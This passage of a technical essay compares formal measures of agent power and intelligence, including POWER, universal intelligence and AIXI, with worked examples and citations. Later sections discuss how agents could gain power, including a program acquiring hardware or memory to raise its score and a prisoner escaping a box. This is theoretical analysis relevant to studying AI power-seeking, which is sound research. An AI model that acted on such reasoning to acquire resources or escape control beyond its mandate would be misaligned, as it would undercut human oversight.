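*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the score can depend on the weights. For any computable policy, however silly, Leike and Hutter construct weights that strongly favour an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. The AIXI for these weights follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. That AIXI has the highest possible score under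 these weights, and the policy behaves almost identically, so the policy also scores close to the maximum. An AIXI designed for one machine can likewise score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

A bad choice of machine does less damage in pure prediction, where it causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. This is because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. But an agent whose initial bias keeps it from trying an action never finds out what would have happened, so the bias can last forever.

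One reply is to allow only simple machines. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly capable agents, and they found that natural choices didn't much change the ranking of their example agents. The machines in the counterexamples do look contrived. A related construction by Leike and Hutter requires every program to be longer than the number of steps the agent lives, which they themselves call unnatural. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. Alexander and colleagues study one property that such a machine might have, which is that swapping rewards and punishments leaves the scoring symmetrical. Requiring this property would rule out some machines but still leave more than one to choose from.

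Test results are mildly encouraging. Legg and Veness got a sensible order of agents from the first and only machine they tried, and reported much the same results when they changed the number of symbols or the layout of the tape. Vadinský confirmed that changing the observations made little difference, but he found that changing the number of available actions did have an effect, and in his slides it altered the ranking of the agents. He suspected that the agents' settings were too closely tuned to the five-symbol version. These tests all used small variations on one language, so we can infer little from them about a very different one.

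Another option is to choose a reference machine for a purpose rather than look for a neutral one. Legg and Veness suggested that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that challenges would come up in the test about as often as they do in life. Hernández-Orallo deliberately uses a machine with a lot of human culture built into it. This seems the most practical option, but the score then measures ability in the kind of world the designers had in mind, so calling it universal would be misleading.

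## How the order of averaging and maximising separates the two

A situation score and an agent score would differ even if they used the same goals and weights, which would remove any dispute over reference machines. A situation score takes the best policy's result for each goal and then averages those results. An agent score averages one agent's results over all the goals, so finding the best agent means averaging first and maximising afterwards.

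For example, with the two equally weighted goals from the candy world, an agent that must make the same choice under both goals can average at most 0.5, while one that can choose separately for each goal can average 0.85.

### The chain of inequalities

Write w(μ) for the weight of an environment μ, with its goal built in, and V(π, μ) for the value that agent π achieves there. Let ρ range over all possible agents. Then for every agent π,

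Σ w(μ) V(π, μ) ≤ max over ρ of Σ w(μ) V(ρ, μ) ≤ Σ w(μ) × (max over ρ of V(ρ, μ)).

An agent's average value across environments is at most the highest average that any single agent could achieve. That highest average is at most the average of the best value achievable in each environment.

The left-hand inequality holds because π is one of the agents in the running for the maximum. For the right-hand one, let π* be the agent with the best average. In each environment, π* achieves at most the optimal value for that environment, since the optimal value is the highest that any agent could achieve there. Multiplying both sides by the environment's weight, which is never negative, and adding up over all environments keeps the inequality:

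Σ w(μ) V(π*, μ) ≤ Σ w(μ) × (max over ρ of V(ρ, μ)).

The left side of this is the middle term of the chain.

With Legg and Hutter's weights, the left-hand term is universal intelligence and the middle term is the score of AIXI. The right-hand term is a situation score if every environment with nonzero weight has the same dynamics, starting state and discount rate, so that only the goal varies. Subtracting the reward of the current state and rescaling turns this score into POWER. Every agent collects that reward, so the same correction applies to all three terms and does not change their order. If the weights cover different worlds, the right-hand term is an average over situations as well as goals.

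The chain of inequalities follows directly from the published definitions. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proves both for any finite or countable set of environments whose weights add up to 1. He calls the policy that knows the environment in advance "infeasible", since a real agent would seldom have that knowledge.

All of this concerns averages, and the agent with the best average can lose to a specialist in a particular environment. The coin-guessing game from the previous section has an example:

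| Player | Fair coins (weight 1/2) | Always heads (1/4) | Always tails (1/4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses "one" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Best single rule (AIXI for these weights) | 0.34 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.545 |
| Player who knows which coins are in use | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.750 |

### The value of knowing in advance

The difference between the middle and right-hand terms is what the best agent would gain, on average, if it learned before its first move which environment it was in. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information. In the coin game it is 0.205, of which 0.125 comes from the coins that always land tails, where a wrong first guess loses half of the total reward. The other 0.080 comes from the fair coins, where the player keeps guessing "two" or "zero" until a toss rules that guess out.

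The gap disappears if a single agent can be optimal in every environment that has weight. This would happen in the coin game if the opening observation identified the coins, because one rule could then specify the best action for each pair.

The gap can also be almost as large as the whole scale. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. Suppose only one of a thousand buttons leads to heaven, and each is equally likely to be the right one. No agent, however intelligent, can average more than 0.001, while an agent that knew the right button would average 1.

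A longer life helps the agent only if its early mistakes are not permanent. Hutter looks at the average reward per round as the agent's life gets longer. He proves that, on this measure, the agent with the best weighted average will catch up with the informed optimum in every environment, provided that some agent could do so. The condition holds for ergodic MDPs, which are roughly those where no action makes part of the world permanently unreachable. It fails for the thousand buttons and for the candy world, where the agent is stuck with its first choice.

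The proof also bounds the best agent's shortfall in each environment. The gap is the weighted sum of these shortfalls, none of which is negative, so the shortfall in any one environment is at most the gap divided by that environment's weight. If the gap is 0.01, an environment with a weight of 1/2 can have a shortfall of at most 0.02. For an environment with a weight of 0.01 or less, the bound is 1 or more, so it rules nothing out when rewards total at most 1. Most tasks that people care about take many bits to describe, so their weights under universal intelligence are far smaller than 0.01. We could therefore infer very little about the agent's performance on any one of them from an average close to the informed optimum.

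Part of the gap may come from not knowing the goal and part from not knowing how the world works, but the gap can't always be divided between the two. For example, a lever might control a lamp. In half of the worlds, pushing the lever up turns the lamp on, and in the other half it turns the lamp off. Independently, half of the goals give a reward of 1 for light and the rest give 1 for darkness. The agent moves the lever once, up or down. It averages 1/2 if it knows neither the goal nor the wiring, and still averages 1/2 if it knows only one of them. If it knows both, it gets 1. Whichever fact it learns second appears to account for the whole gap, so it makes no sense to ask how much is due to the goal alone.

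An agent may also learn its goal late. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies this case, which Turner describes as a game where a human tells an AI its objective some time after the start. Until then, the AI should keep its ability to achieve a wide range of plausible objectives.

Suppose the three rewards in the candy world are independent and uniform, γ is 0.9, and the agent can wait at the start for no reward. If it never learns its goal, it averages 0.5 per step. If it knows the goal at once, it averages 0.75. If it will learn the goal after one step, it should wait, for an average of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Waiting is better than guessing for a delay of up to three steps, but a delay of four steps gives an average of 0.492, which is below 0.5. The calculation uses both orders, averaging before maximising for moves the agent makes before it knows its goal,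 and maximising before averaging for moves it makes afterwards.

### Why goal-blind policies tie

A goal-blind policy isn't told the goal and doesn't respond to rewards, so it does the same thing whatever the goal is. If every state has the same average reward m across goals, then all goal-blind policies have the same average achieved value.

To prove this, let f(s) be the discounted amount of time that the policy can expect to spend in state s. For a goal R, the policy achieves the sum of f(s) × R(s) over all states. The policy doesn't change with the goal, so f doesn't either, and averaging over goals simply replaces each R(s) by m:

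average achieved value = Σ f(s) × m = m × Σ f(s) = m/(1−γ).

The discounted times add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) for every policy. Policies divide this time differently among the states, but each averages m per step.

Independent and identically distributed rewards meet the condition, and so do correlated rewards with equal averages. Turner and colleagues derive the result for an agent that hasn't yet learned how its world works and so acts at random.

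Situation scores still differ under the same goal distribution. In the example with a shutdown state and two rooms, POWER at γ = 1/2 ranges from 0.5 for shutdown to 0.667 for the right-hand room, but a goal-blind policy averages 0.5 in every state. Entering shutdown would not lower its average score, because it doesn't use the options it would lose.

The tie breaks when average rewards differ. If candy averages 0.6 and everything else 0.5, always going to candy is the best policy that ignores the goal. Such a policy can be nearly perfect when the weights are very lopsided. If heaven lies behind the same button in 99.9% of cases, an agent that always presses that button will score at least 0.999.

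A similar result holds for universal intelligence. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) let rewards run from −1 to 1 and pair each environment with a mirror image with every reward's sign reversed. They choose a reference machine on which both members of a pair have the same complexity. An agent that ignores rewards acts identically in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other, and its universal intelligence is exactly 0. Any reference machine can be given this symmetry by starting each program with a keyword that determines whether rewards are reversed. The random sign reversals in Legg and Veness's test have the same effect, so every agent that ignores rewards, not just the one that acts at random, should average zero there.

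Agents that learn from rewards can avoid this tie, since they act differently when the signs change.

### When learners tie as well

Under some weightings, even learners all score the same. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved about search and optimisation, give conditions under which this happens. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) defines no free lunch as the case where every optimiser performs equally well under a given distribution and performance measure. The best-known case gives equal weight to every possible function that an optimiser might face. The paper notes that nearly all of that weight falls on functions that are close to random. An optimiser then can't infer anything about the values it hasn't seen from the ones it has.

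For example, suppose that in each round of a two-option game, the options' rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, independent of each other and of all earlier rewards. Every agent averages 0.5 per round, because past rewards don't help it choose the next option. But an optimiser that had seen the full list of rewards in advance would pick the better option every time and average 2/3. Weighting all possible lists equally therefore lowers the middle term of the chain to the level of a goal-blind policy but leaves the right-hand term unchanged.

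The two measures can therefore reasonably use very different weights. Turner and colleagues can assume independent rewards because each optimal policy is defined for a given goal, so nothing has to be inferred. If an agent score used the same assumption, the agent could return to a state that had given a high reward, but it could never use past rewards to predict the reward of a state it hadn't visited, so a score meant to test the ability to find patterns needs weights that make patterns common.

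Some critics have argued that the no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the standard theorems don't apply because their measure gives simple environments more weight instead of weighting all environments equally. They leave open whether a more general theorem might limit what computable agents can score, though they knew of none. They are right about the standard theorems, but weighting by program length is not enough by itself to prevent a tie between agents.

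Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives every agent, including AIXI, the same score over a life of m steps. In the version with two actions, each program begins with a string of m bits, and the machine swaps the agent's action at every step where the bit is 1. All strings have equal weight, so the environment receives a random sequence of actions whatever the agent does. An agent that knew the string could reverse the swaps and do as well as an informed agent on the original machine, so again only the right-hand term remains. The machine is contrived, but its existence means that the reply to the no-free-lunch objection depends on choosing a sensible machine.

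### Ten rounds with two options

A small example illustrates all of these figures. An agent has two options, A and B. Each option has a fixed reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent knows neither reward at the start. In each of ten rounds, the agent chooses an option and sees that option's reward. All rounds count equally.

A goal-blind policy follows a fixed schedule, such as always A or alternating between the two. Each round averages 0.5, so the total is 5.

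A simple learner tries each option once and then keeps the better one. The two trials average 0.5 each, and the other eight rounds average 2/3, the mean of the larger of two uniform rewards. The total is 1 + 8 × 2/3 = 6.333, or 0.633 per round.

This learner wastes a round when A pays very well. Suppose A pays x in the first round. Sticking with A for the other nine rounds earns 9x. Trying B costs one round, which averages 0.5, and then the agent gets the better of x and B's reward for eight rounds. The better of the two averages (1 + x²)/2, so trying B earns

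0.5 + 8 × (1 + x²)/2 = 4.5 + 4x².

The two plans are equally good when 4x² − 9x + 4.5 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is x = 0.75. The agent should therefore try B only if A gave a reward below 0.75. It has no reason to delay trying B, since a discovery is worth more when there are more rounds left to use it.

To find the best learner's average total, we add up its expected total over all values of x:

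∫ from 0 to 0.75 of (x + 4.5 + 4x²) dx + ∫ from 0.75 to 1 of 10x dx = 4.219 + 2.188 = 6.406.

This is 0.641 per round, the most that any agent can average without advance knowledge.

An informed optimiser knows both rewards and always takes the larger, so it averages 2/3 per round and 6.667 in total.

| Policy | Total | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-blind | 5.000 | 0.500 |
| Tries both, keeps the better | 6.333 | 0.633 |
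| Best learner | 6.406 | 0.641 |
| Informed optimiser | 6.667 | 0.667 |

Knowing the rewards in advance is thus worth about 0.260 over the ten rounds. The blind first choice accounts for 0.167 of this, trying B when it turns out to be worse accounts for another 0.070, and sticking with A when B was better accounts for the remaining 0.023.

The number of rounds affects the learner's average but not the informed optimiser's, which is always 0.667 per round. With one round, every agent without advance knowledge averages 0.5. The best learner averages 0.563 per round with two rounds and 0.664 with a hundred. The options are the same in each case, but more rounds give the learner more time to make up for what it loses while finding out which option is better.

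Extra options can also raise the informed optimiser's average without raising anyone else's. With a thousand options and a single round, the informed optimiser would average 1000/1001 and everyone else would still average 0.5.

### Which comparisons are valid

The figures in the last table can be compared because they use the same goal distribution, reward scale, starting position and number of rounds. For example, the best learner captures 84% of the difference between a goal-blind policy and an informed optimiser, and the simple learner 80%.

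Published scores rarely have this much in common. POWER is an average reward per step, so doubling all the rewards doubles it. Universal intelligence is a weighted sum of total rewards, each at most 1, and the weights depend on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter point out that some computable environments always give the maximum reward ("heaven") and others always give none ("hell"), so no agent can score exactly 0 or 1. How close an agent can get to either depends on the machine. An agent that ignores rewards scores 0 on Alexander and Hutter's scale but 0.5 in the ten-round game. The difference or ratio between a POWER of 0.7 and a universal intelligence of 0.6 is therefore meaningless.

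A high situation score doesn't imply a high agent score, or vice versa. The thousand-option choice has POWER of almost 1, but a goal-blind agent would still average 0.5 there. AIXI would have the top universal intelligence even in a shutdown state with POWER of 0.5.

The chain implies that any agent's average score is a lower bound on the situation score, provided that both figures come from the same situation and use the same goals, weights and scale. If an agent averages 0.64, the situation score must be at least 0.64. This is useful when a world is too large to solve, because running a competent agent still gives a lower bound. The bound also holds for an agent that knows its goal, which can beat the best learner but not the informed optimiser. A low average gives no upper bound, because an agent that averages 0.5 may have done as well as the situation allowed or may have fallen far short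 of it.

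## Scoring a particular agent in a particular situation

A lottery player could follow a policy that picks the winning ticket. POWER counts this policy because it averages what the best policy for each goal would achieve. Turner and colleagues admit in an appendix that this is awkward, because it seems wrong to say that the player has the power to win.

The problem arises when the winner is already settled but the player doesn't know which it is, as with scratch cards. The winning card is in the shop and is no harder to pick up than the others, so the best policy picks it up. If the draw instead comes later and is random, no way of choosing a single ticket is better than any other. Treating the scratch card player's ignorance as chance, so that any card wins with a probability of one in a million, would make the transitions depend on who was in the shop. A shop assistant who had seen the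 printer's records would need different probabilities for the same cards.

Turner gave another example in a June 2020 talk, which he posted under his username, TurnTrout. A dozen soldiers are about to shoot someone. Turner suggested that human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate everyone watching. For almost any goal, the optimal policy is to make those twitches and then pursue the goal, so the person's average optimal value is still high. As with the scratch card, though, the person has no way of finding that policy. One commenter cited epilepsy as evidence that such movements exist, while another found the idea plausible but wasn't sure it was probable.

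### Using the agent's own policy

Turner and colleagues deal with this by replacing the best policy with the output of a goal-to-policy rule, which they call "pol". The rule takes a goal and a discount rate and returns a policy, which is, informally, the best one the agent knows about. If V(π, s, R) is the value that policy π achieves for goal R from state s, the score is

POWER for a limited agent = (1−γ)/γ × E[V(pol(R, γ), s, R) − R(s)].

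This is the formula for POWER with achieved value in place of optimal value, and it scores the agent and the situation jointly. If the rule returns an optimal policy for every goal, the two values are equal and the formula gives ordinary POWER. An agent is goal-blind if the rule returns the same policy for every goal. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, a goal-blind agent's score in every state is the average reward.

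One can estimate a joint score by sampling goals, as for POWER, but running the agent's own policy for each goal. The hard part is knowing what the agent would do if it had goals other than its own.

The policies in the paper depend only on the current state. In his talk, Turner described a rule that takes both a goal and the agent's history of observations as input, which suits an agent that is still learning about its surroundings.

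A joint score can't exceed POWER for the same state, goals and discount rate, but it can fall below the goal-blind average. Suppose two buttons lead to two final states with independent uniform rewards, and someone has swapped the labels. A person who trusts the labels always gets the worse state and averages 1/3, but would average 2/3 with correct labels. POWER is 2/3 in both cases because the best policy presses the button for the better state regardless of the labels.

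*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies swaps of this kind. For each goal a person might have, it considers how likely the person would be to attain that goal if they were pursuing it, whether or not they pursue it well. In its example, an interface delivers either of two goals with a probability of 90%. After a swap, the person behaves as before and never attains either goal. An observer who watched the outcomes could work out which goal the person was pursuing exactly as well as before the swap.

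Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the *general* ability to serve, but she has the *specific* ability only when she is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball. An agent score is closer to general ability and a joint score to specific ability. Someone who rolls a six or buys a winning scratch card was able to do so in a thin sense, but had no control over the result. On the best-known analysis of ability, someone can do a thing if trying would lead them to do it. A goal-to-policy rule has the same form, because it specifies what the agent would do if it had a certain goal, whether or not it could ever have that goal.

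### The left and right branches

Turner and colleagues illustrate their definition with a world in which the number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. At the start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

An agent that explores this world by trial and error will soon reach both final states on the left and the fifth state on the right, but it will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. Turner and colleagues compare three agents: one that has learned nothing and acts at random, one that has learned everything except the rare actions, and one that knows the whole world. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, their scores are as follows.

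| Agent | At the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knows all but the rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Knows everything (POWER) | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

From the start, the partly informed agent can choose the best of three final states, and the fully informed agent can choose the best of five. Going left leaves both agents with two states to choose from. Going right leaves the fully informed agent with three, but the partly informed agent can only end up in the fifth state.

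So the right branch has more POWER, but the partly informed agent has more power on the left. It will also tend to go left, because the best of its three known states is on the left for two thirds of goals. An optimal agent would go right for three fifths of goals. Using POWER to predict the partly informed agent's behaviour would therefore give the wrong direction. Turner made a related point on AXRP in 2021, that an agent won't seek power if it knows how to bring about some outcomes but has no idea how to carry out the plans that would gain it power.

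Such a prediction can go out of date quickly. If the partly informed agent learns about one of the rare actions, the right branch becomes worth 2/3 to it, the same as the left. If it learns about both, the right branch is worth 3/4 and becomes the better choice. A limited agent can therefore gain power by improving its rule as well as by moving to a better state.

### Two options or nine

A simpler example shows how the agent and the situation together determine the score. Suppose a situation offers k final states with independent uniform rewards, and the agent can compare up to j of them. Which states it compares doesn't depend on their rewards, and it chooses the best of those. Its score is then m/(m+1), where m is the smaller of j and k.

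| | 2 options | 9 options |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that can compare 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Agent that can compare 9 | 0.667 | 0.900 |

When an agent has only two options and can compare only two, adding just options or just ability doesn't raise the score. Adding both raises it by 0.233.

So we can't write the score as the sum of a number that depends only on the agent and a number that depends only on the situation. If we could, going from two options to nine would add the same amount to both agents' scores, but it adds nothing to one and 0.233 to the other. We can't write the score as a product of two such numbers either, because then the extra options would raise both scores by the same percentage.

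Rescaling the scores, for example logarithmically, doesn't help either. The agent that compares two options gets the same score in both situations, so the two situations would have to contribute equally to the score. Both agents get the same score when there are two options, so the two agents would also have to contribute equally. All four scores would then have to be equal, and they aren't.

So it makes no sense to ask how much of the 0.9 is due to the agent. Averaging over the two orders in which the agent and the situation might improve would give each of them half of the 0.233, but that split is only a convention.

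The table also shows how a test can mislead. The two agents look equally good in a situation with two options, and the two situations look equally good if only the weaker agent is tested.

### Separating skill from opportunity

Although no exact split exists, there are useful ways to compare agents and situations. The safest is to vary one at a time and report what stayed fixed. For example, "going from two options to nine adds 0.233 for an agent that can compare nine" is true and clear, though it doesn't apply to other agents.

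Another way is to compare the joint score with POWER in the same situation, either as a ratio (the joint score divided by POWER) or as a shortfall (POWER minus the joint score). A third figure, used for the ten-round game in the previous section, is the fraction of the gap between a goal-blind policy and the optimum that the agent closes. The table below gives all three for the agent that can compare two options.

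| | 2 options | 9 options | 9 options, 1 added to every reward | 9 options, every reward doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to POWER | 1 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Shortfall from POWER | 0 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.467 |
| Share of the distance covered | 100% | 42% | 42% | 42% |

The ratio depends on more than the agent's skill. The same agent gets 1 with two options and 0.74 with nine. The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward raises it from 0.74 to 0.88 without changing the choice. A goal-blind agent gets 0.56 with nine options, which could easily be mistaken for moderate competence.

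The shortfall measures how much the agent loses in this situation because of its limitations. An adviser who knew the agent's goal and could compare all nine options could improve the agent's result by up to 0.233, but would add nothing if there were only two options. The shortfall stays the same when every reward rises by the same amount, but it depends on the units of reward.

Neither change to the reward scale affects the share of the distance covered, so it is the best of the three for comparing results across tests. A goal-blind agent gets 0%, and the person who trusts the swapped labels gets −100%. The share is undefined where only one future is possible, because there is no distance to cover. It still depends on the situation, as the first two columns show. It is therefore best to report the joint score, POWER and the goal-blind average together, so that readers can calculate the rest.

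### When more options make things worse

Adding an option never lowers POWER, since the best policy doesn't have to use it, but real people may find it harder to choose from a longer list. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, include this difficulty in their measure of human power. They assume that an AI system doesn't know the person's goal but models the person as a rule that assigns a policy to each goal.

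Heitzig and Potham raise the discounted probability of reaching each goal to a power greater than 1, add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. They suggest squaring as a natural choice. Someone who could reach any one of eight goals for certain would have 3 bits of power.

Suppose each item on a menu meets one possible goal, and a person is 11 times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other item. With k items, they get what they want with probability 11/(10+k). The results below leave out discounting.

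| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power of this person | Power of a perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 92% | 0.75 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 55% | 1.60 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 100 | 10% | 0 bits | 6.64 bits |

The best menu length for this person is ten items, which agrees with a formula Heitzig and Potham derive. A menu of 100 items is worth no more to this person than a menu of one.

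This decline depends on the squaring as well as on human error. Without the squaring, the total would be 11k/(10+k), which keeps rising towards 11 as the menu gets longer. Heitzig and Potham require an exponent above 1 because they think a person has more power when choosing between two certain outcomes than between two coin tosses. That view is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what power is. Someone who disagreed with it could accept the same model of human error and still prefer the longer menu.

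Heitzig and Potham's other example is a person who orders an AI system to do A or B. The system can act at once, or it can ask for confirmation and start again if it doesn't get it. Suppose the person makes a mistake 10% of the time at each step, and γ is 0.99. By their formula, the discounted probability that the person gets what they want is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two, so one confirmation is best. For someone who never makes mistakes, a confirmation only causes delay and lowers the probability from 0.990 to 0.980, so adding one lowers the situation score even though it raises the joint score.

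These results depend on how accurate the model of the person is. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking, particularly about human behaviour. If the system in the menu example modelled the person as 101 times as likely to pick the right item as any other, it would use the formula and offer 100 items. It would calculate that the person had a lot of power, but the real person would have 0 bits.

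### Does the agent have a place to put a goal?

After Turner's talk, Daniel Filan questioned whether agents are functions from goals to policies. A learning algorithm such as Q-learning is one, since it can learn to pursue whatever reward it receives. But the things we usually call agents are the results of learning. A network already trained on an Atari game just plays that game. It may have a goal somewhere in its weights, but there is no obvious place to put in a different one.

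Turner replied that the division into a goal and a rule can be a useful abstraction even when it isn't literally true, especially for understanding what people mean when they call someone powerful. He agreed that the objection would be a concern for anyone trying to look at an actual agent and work out its rule.

Anyone who wants to score the Atari network has to decide which policy it follows for each goal, and there are at least two ways to do this. One is to keep the network as it is, so that it follows the same policy for every goal. The network is then goal-blind and scores 1/2 with independent uniform rewards, however well it plays. The other is to retrain it for each goal and score the results. The score may then be high, but it belongs to the training process, including its data and computing time, because the finished network can't retrain itself. In his thesis, Turner extended his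 theorems on power-seeking to decision procedures whose target one can change by adjusting their parameters, and he says that useful training processes are often of this kind. This supports the second approach but doesn't give the finished network any more power.

Many systems fall between these extremes because they respond to some differences between goals and not to others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that different goals may lead to the same behaviour. If a system has only two ways of behaving, then for any goal it can do no better than the better of the two, even if it accepts a hundred different instructions.

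### Which policies can the agent find?

Ben Pace, another member of the audience, said that he didn't have a good sense of how to define which solutions a human could find. The objection is serious because the person's score depends almost entirely on that definition. The person facing the soldiers is powerful if it includes the twitches that disable them, and nearly helpless otherwise.

Turner suggested choosing an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, by Legg and Hutter's measure or some more ordinary standard, and giving it different reward functions. One could limit the history it learns from, or stop its search after a certain time. He said he didn't have clean answers yet.

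Limiting an agent's search at least makes its ability to reach an outcome a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. Suppose a person can keep what they have or try to open a safe with a three-digit code, and the two outcomes have independent uniform rewards. Trying is free, and if they fail, they keep what they have. If they open the safe with probability p whenever they prefer its contents, their score is 1/2 + p/6. The score is 0.502 with ten guesses (p = 1%), 0.583 with 500 guesses, and 0.667 if they know the code, while POWER is 0.667 in all three cases.

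This works because guessing codes is a simple kind of search. Estimating how likely a person is to think of bribing the guard is much harder. Matching on universal intelligence doesn't solve this problem, since two algorithms with the same score could deal with safes and guards in completely different ways.

Another approach is to observe what people achieve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define two statistics that one can estimate from records of people using a system. The first is how often people attain their goal, and the second is how many of the possible goals a typical interaction satisfies, intended or not. If a typical interaction satisfies two of eight possible goals, chance alone would give a success rate of 25%, so users who succeed 90% of the time are doing much better than chance.

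If people pursue every goal equally often, the success rate is an undiscounted joint score, averaged over those users. But people probably avoid goals they expect to fail at, so the raw rate is likely too high. We can reweight the records to correct for goals that people seldom pursue, but not for goals that nobody tries, which are often the ones that matter for judging whether people have lost power.

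### Does a good plan already count as power?

Rob Miles asked how an agent's power could ever change. Someone who gets out of a box seems to gain power, but if they already had a good plan for getting out, they may have had that power while still inside.

Turner called this the big issue with defining power by optimal value. He said that an agent with consistent beliefs about the future shouldn't expect to gain power, although events can surprise it. A prisoner would see himself as having much more power only if escaping was too hard for him, or he thought it was, and someone then let him out.

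For a very patient agent, we can prove that no action increases POWER in expectation. For each goal, the best policy could have begun with any action available now, so it does at least as well as taking that action and then continuing in the best way. When we average over goals, POWER before the action is therefore at least as high as the expected POWER after it. The agent can seek POWER only in the relative sense, by choosing actions that preserve more of it than the alternatives would.

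A joint score can rise, because the agent's own policies may never have included the helpful action. Suppose a prisoner who doesn't know how to escape from a box has only one possible future inside it, and the world outside has POWER of 3/4. The prisoner's score is 1/2 inside the box. If someone opens the door, the score rises to 3/4, provided the prisoner can make full use of the options outside.

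Suppose the prisoner has a plan that is certain to work and takes ten steps. By the rule for waiting given earlier, their score inside the box is already about 0.73 at a γ of 0.99, if we ignore the option of staying put. Opening the door adds only 0.02. If the plan works half the time and the prisoner is very patient, the score is 0.625 before the attempt. It rises to 0.75 if the plan works and falls to 0.5 if it fails, so the expected change is zero.

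Miles was therefore right that a prisoner with a good plan already has most of the power, as the joint score shows. A guard who doesn't know about the plan would put the prisoner's score at 1/2 and would think the prisoner gained a lot of power by escaping.

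## When resources and other agents are part of the situation

A prisoner who has memorised an escape plan has a better goal-to-policy rule than one who hasn't. If an earlier inmate scratched the same plan on the cell wall, the plan is part of the state, not the rule. The prisoner's chances of escape are about the same either way, so it seems to matter little here whether the plan is counted as part of the agent or the situation. The distinction matters more for a computer program, because its memory, processor and code are all physical things that it may be able to change.

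Both POWER and universal intelligence treat the agent as separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as the traditional way to model rational action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can rewrite the player's mind. POWER goes further by assuming that finding and running the best policy for each goal takes no computing.

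### What the separation leaves out

Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent separate from its environment is immortal. Legg and Hutter's environments can stop giving rewards, but they can't switch the agent off or edit its rule. An agent that ignores possible changes to its own memory may therefore take large risks.

POWER can account for the simplest case, being switched off, because the list of states can include one for it. Partial damage is harder to account for. If half of a robot's memory fails, the robot may still have all the actions it had before. Its POWER then stays the same, even though the robot can no longer work out which actions to take.

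There is a second problem if the environment can read the agent's code. Orseau and Ring show that for any agent, there is then an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Two programs that would choose the same action after every history could get different rewards because their code differs. Universal intelligence can't account for this difference, because it defines an agent entirely by which action follows which history.

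*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which the separation is safe. It models an agent as a small machine inside a larger computation, such as the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. If, over some fixed number of steps, outside events can affect the machine's internal cells only through its input cells, the machine is equivalent to an ordinary agent acting on an outside world. A chess program on a locked server roughly meets this condition, but a program that can get someone to install more memory in its server does not.

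### Self-improvement: a better rule or a better state?

Suppose the earlier agent, which could compare only two of its nine possible final states, is a program. If it installs a chip that lets it compare all nine, its score rises from 0.667 to 0.9.

If we count the chip as part of the agent, the program now has a better goal-to-policy rule and its state is unchanged. If we count the chip as part of the world, the program's rule was always "compare as many states as the hardware allows", and the program has moved to a better state. Both descriptions are correct and give the same joint scores.

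It would be a mistake for a forecaster to add 0.233 because the program will be smarter and then another 0.233 because it will have more computing power. The score would be 1.133, which is impossible when no reward exceeds 1. Most real forecasts have no such maximum, so an impossible score would not reveal the error.

The chip doesn't raise POWER under either description. POWER is already 0.9 without the chip, since the best policy for each goal goes to the best of the nine states. If installing the chip takes one step and γ is 0.99, the rule for waiting gives a POWER of 0.896, so installing it slightly lowers an optimal agent's score. For the program that can compare only two states, the same step raises the score from 0.667 to 0.896. Computing power that only helps an agent think is therefore valuable to limited agents but not to the optimal agent that POWER assumes.

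Hardware often also makes new outcomes possible. A server can help its owner think, but the owner can also rent it out or use it to run machinery. Suppose a server increases the number of options a program has from two to nine, and the number it can compare from two to nine. The score rises by 0.233, as in the earlier table, but only because both numbers increase. Crediting each increase with how much the score would fall without it gives a total of 0.467, twice the real gain.

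To avoid this, one should decide where the agent ends before the change happens and keep to that decision afterwards. For software, a reasonable test is what would be transferred if the program were copied to another computer. The code and any trained network weights would be, but the chips would not. By this test, a better search algorithm improves the rule, and a new chip improves the state. Notes a program has saved to disk could count as part of either, so anyone reporting a score should say how they counted them.

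### Limiting the policies to what the hardware can run

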